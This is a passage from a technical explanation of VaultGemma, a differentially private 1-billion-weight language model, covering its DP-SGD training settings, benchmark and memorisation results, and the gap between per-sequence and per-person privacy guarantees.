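Google used these scaling laws to plan VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion weights that it released in September 2025. *VaultGemma* describes training the model from random weights with DP-SGD on the 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text that Google had used for Gemma 2. The run took 100,000 steps with σ ≈ 0.614 and an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences of 1,024 tokens each. The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per sequence. The final loss was within 1% of what the scaling laws predicted.

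The technical report doesn't state the number of epochs, but multiplying its figures for steps, batch size and sequence length gives about 53 trillion tokens, or roughly four passes over the 13 trillion tokens in the dataset. That is about 53,000 tokens per weight. By the compute formula above, the run took about 3 × 10²³ operations, on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips.

Four epochs is very few for private training, and the low σ suggests that computation was the limit. The dataset has about 12.7 billion sequences, so each step sampled about one in 25,000 of them. σ was 0.614, far below the level where σ/B flattens, so doubling the batch size would have nearly halved the noise in each step. The developers had already shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to allow larger batches.

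The next table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a non-private Google model of similar size, and with the 1.5-billion-weight version of GPT-2 from 2019. The scores are percentages of correct answers. The guessing column gives the score expected from choosing an option at random.

| Test | Guessing | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-C, harder school science questions | 25 | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
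| ARC-E, easier school science questions | 25 | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing how a scene continues | 25 | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA, everyday physical reasoning | 50 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| SIQA, social situations | 33 | 46.2 | 49.3 | |
| BoolQ, yes-or-no questions about a passage | 50 | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA, general knowledge | about 0 | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google describes VaultGemma's performance as comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. That is slightly generous, because GPT-2 scores higher on three of the six tests they share, one of them by 13 points. VaultGemma scores close to chance on the harder science questions, and its BoolQ score is about what a model would get by always answering yes. It trails Gemma 3 most on TriviaQA, which depends on knowing individual facts.

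The developers also tested for memorisation. They prompted each model with 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of its training text and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. Every non-private Gemma model reproduced some of its training text, and VaultGemma reproduced none that they could detect. The test detects only near-verbatim copying, so a model could pass it and still reveal a private fact in different words. The formal guarantee protects against that.

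VaultGemma still appears to be the largest open language model pre-trained with differential privacy. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which describes Google's software for private training, reports private fine-tuning of models with several billion weights, but the pre-training run it names is VaultGemma. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) also uses VaultGemma as its example of a privately pre-trained model.

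### Facts that appear in few sequences

Google's announcement of *VaultGemma* explains the guarantee informally. The model essentially doesn't learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but it can generally learn a fact that many sequences mention.

The training settings give a rough idea of how many sequences must contain a fact for it to stand out from the noise. On average, a sequence enters about four batches, and each time it moves the averaged gradient by at most C/B. The accumulated noise from all 100,000 steps has a standard deviation of about 194C/B. One sequence can shift the weights by at most about 0.02 of that standard deviation, so it takes roughly 50 sequences pushing in the same direction to shift them by one. Real gradients don't line up perfectly, so more sequences would be needed in practice.

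*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff* measured the effect on VaultGemma's knowledge. The researchers gave each model the titles of Wikipedia articles and had it write the articles. They then used another model to split the text into individual claims and check them against the original articles. The table shows the average percentage of claims that the originals supported.

| Articles | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-2, 1.5 billion weights |
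|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI topics | 43.2 | 51.9 | 49.4 | 27.7 |
| Science topics | 39.5 | 50.4 | 50.3 | 39.1 |
| Random older articles | 22.0 | 26.6 | 28.7 | 17.6 |

VaultGemma scored below both non-private Gemma models on every test set. Gemma 2 2B was trained on the same mixture of text but has twice as many weights. The science result is the most striking. VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2, although the science articles, which were created on Wikipedia after 2020, were probably in VaultGemma's training data and can't have been in GPT-2's.

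In a separate experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 for 15 epochs on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, which appeared between 1 and 60 times per epoch. Without noise, the pre-trained model learned facts that appeared once per epoch. At ε of 13 or less, it learned none, even those it had seen 900 times in total. The number of repetitions a model needs also depends on the sizes of the dataset and the batch, so VaultGemma would not necessarily need more than 900. The invented facts add up to only 580 examples per epoch, so if they were the whole training set, σ/B at σ = 1 was more than a thousand times higher than VaultGemma's.

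### Protecting a sequence or protecting a person

VaultGemma's guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, which rarely corresponds to one person. The training software split long documents across several sequences and packed short ones together. It could also sample the same document up to seven times, with each copy counted separately. Under the standard rule for groups of records, the guarantee for text that appears in seven sequences weakens to ε = 14 and δ ≈ 2 × 10⁻⁵. For someone whose writing fills 13 sequences, about 10,000 words, the rule gives a δ above 1, which is no guarantee. A direct calculation for DP-SGD would give a better bound, but the technical report doesn't include one.

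Google acknowledges that protecting whole users is better when data can be clearly linked to people. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a guide to private synthetic data, describes two ways to protect whole users. A trainer can limit each person to at most b examples and apply the group rule. If b = 1, this is ordinary DP-SGD. Alternatively, the trainer can use an algorithm that limits each person's total contribution directly, for instance by combining all of a person's gradients into one before clipping it.

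Both methods shrink the effective dataset, because N becomes the number of people. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a language model on emails from the energy company Enron with a privacy guarantee for each user. The dataset had about 80,000 emails but only 148 users. With very large batches, σ/B is proportional to 1/N, so protecting users instead of emails makes the noise about 540 times larger for the same μ and number of steps. Clipping also limits each user to one gradient, however many emails they wrote.

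It is also hard to decide whose data an email is. The Enron experiment used only folders of sent mail, because received emails, forwarded messages and duplicated threads can have several authors and are more complicated to handle. The guarantee therefore covers what each user wrote, but not what others wrote about them. Web text is even harder to assign, since its authors are often unknown and the people it mentions usually didn't write it.

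McKenna and colleagues estimate what it would take to guarantee privacy for each person at a larger scale. To train a model of a billion weights efficiently, a developer could collect text from a billion people and use ε ≈ 10 and about 10²³ operations. Without privacy, two billion examples would be enough for a model 20 times as large. Few organisations have that many users. By the same scaling laws, a hospital group with 10 million patients and ε = 4 would do best with a model of about 49 million weights, even with unlimited computing power.
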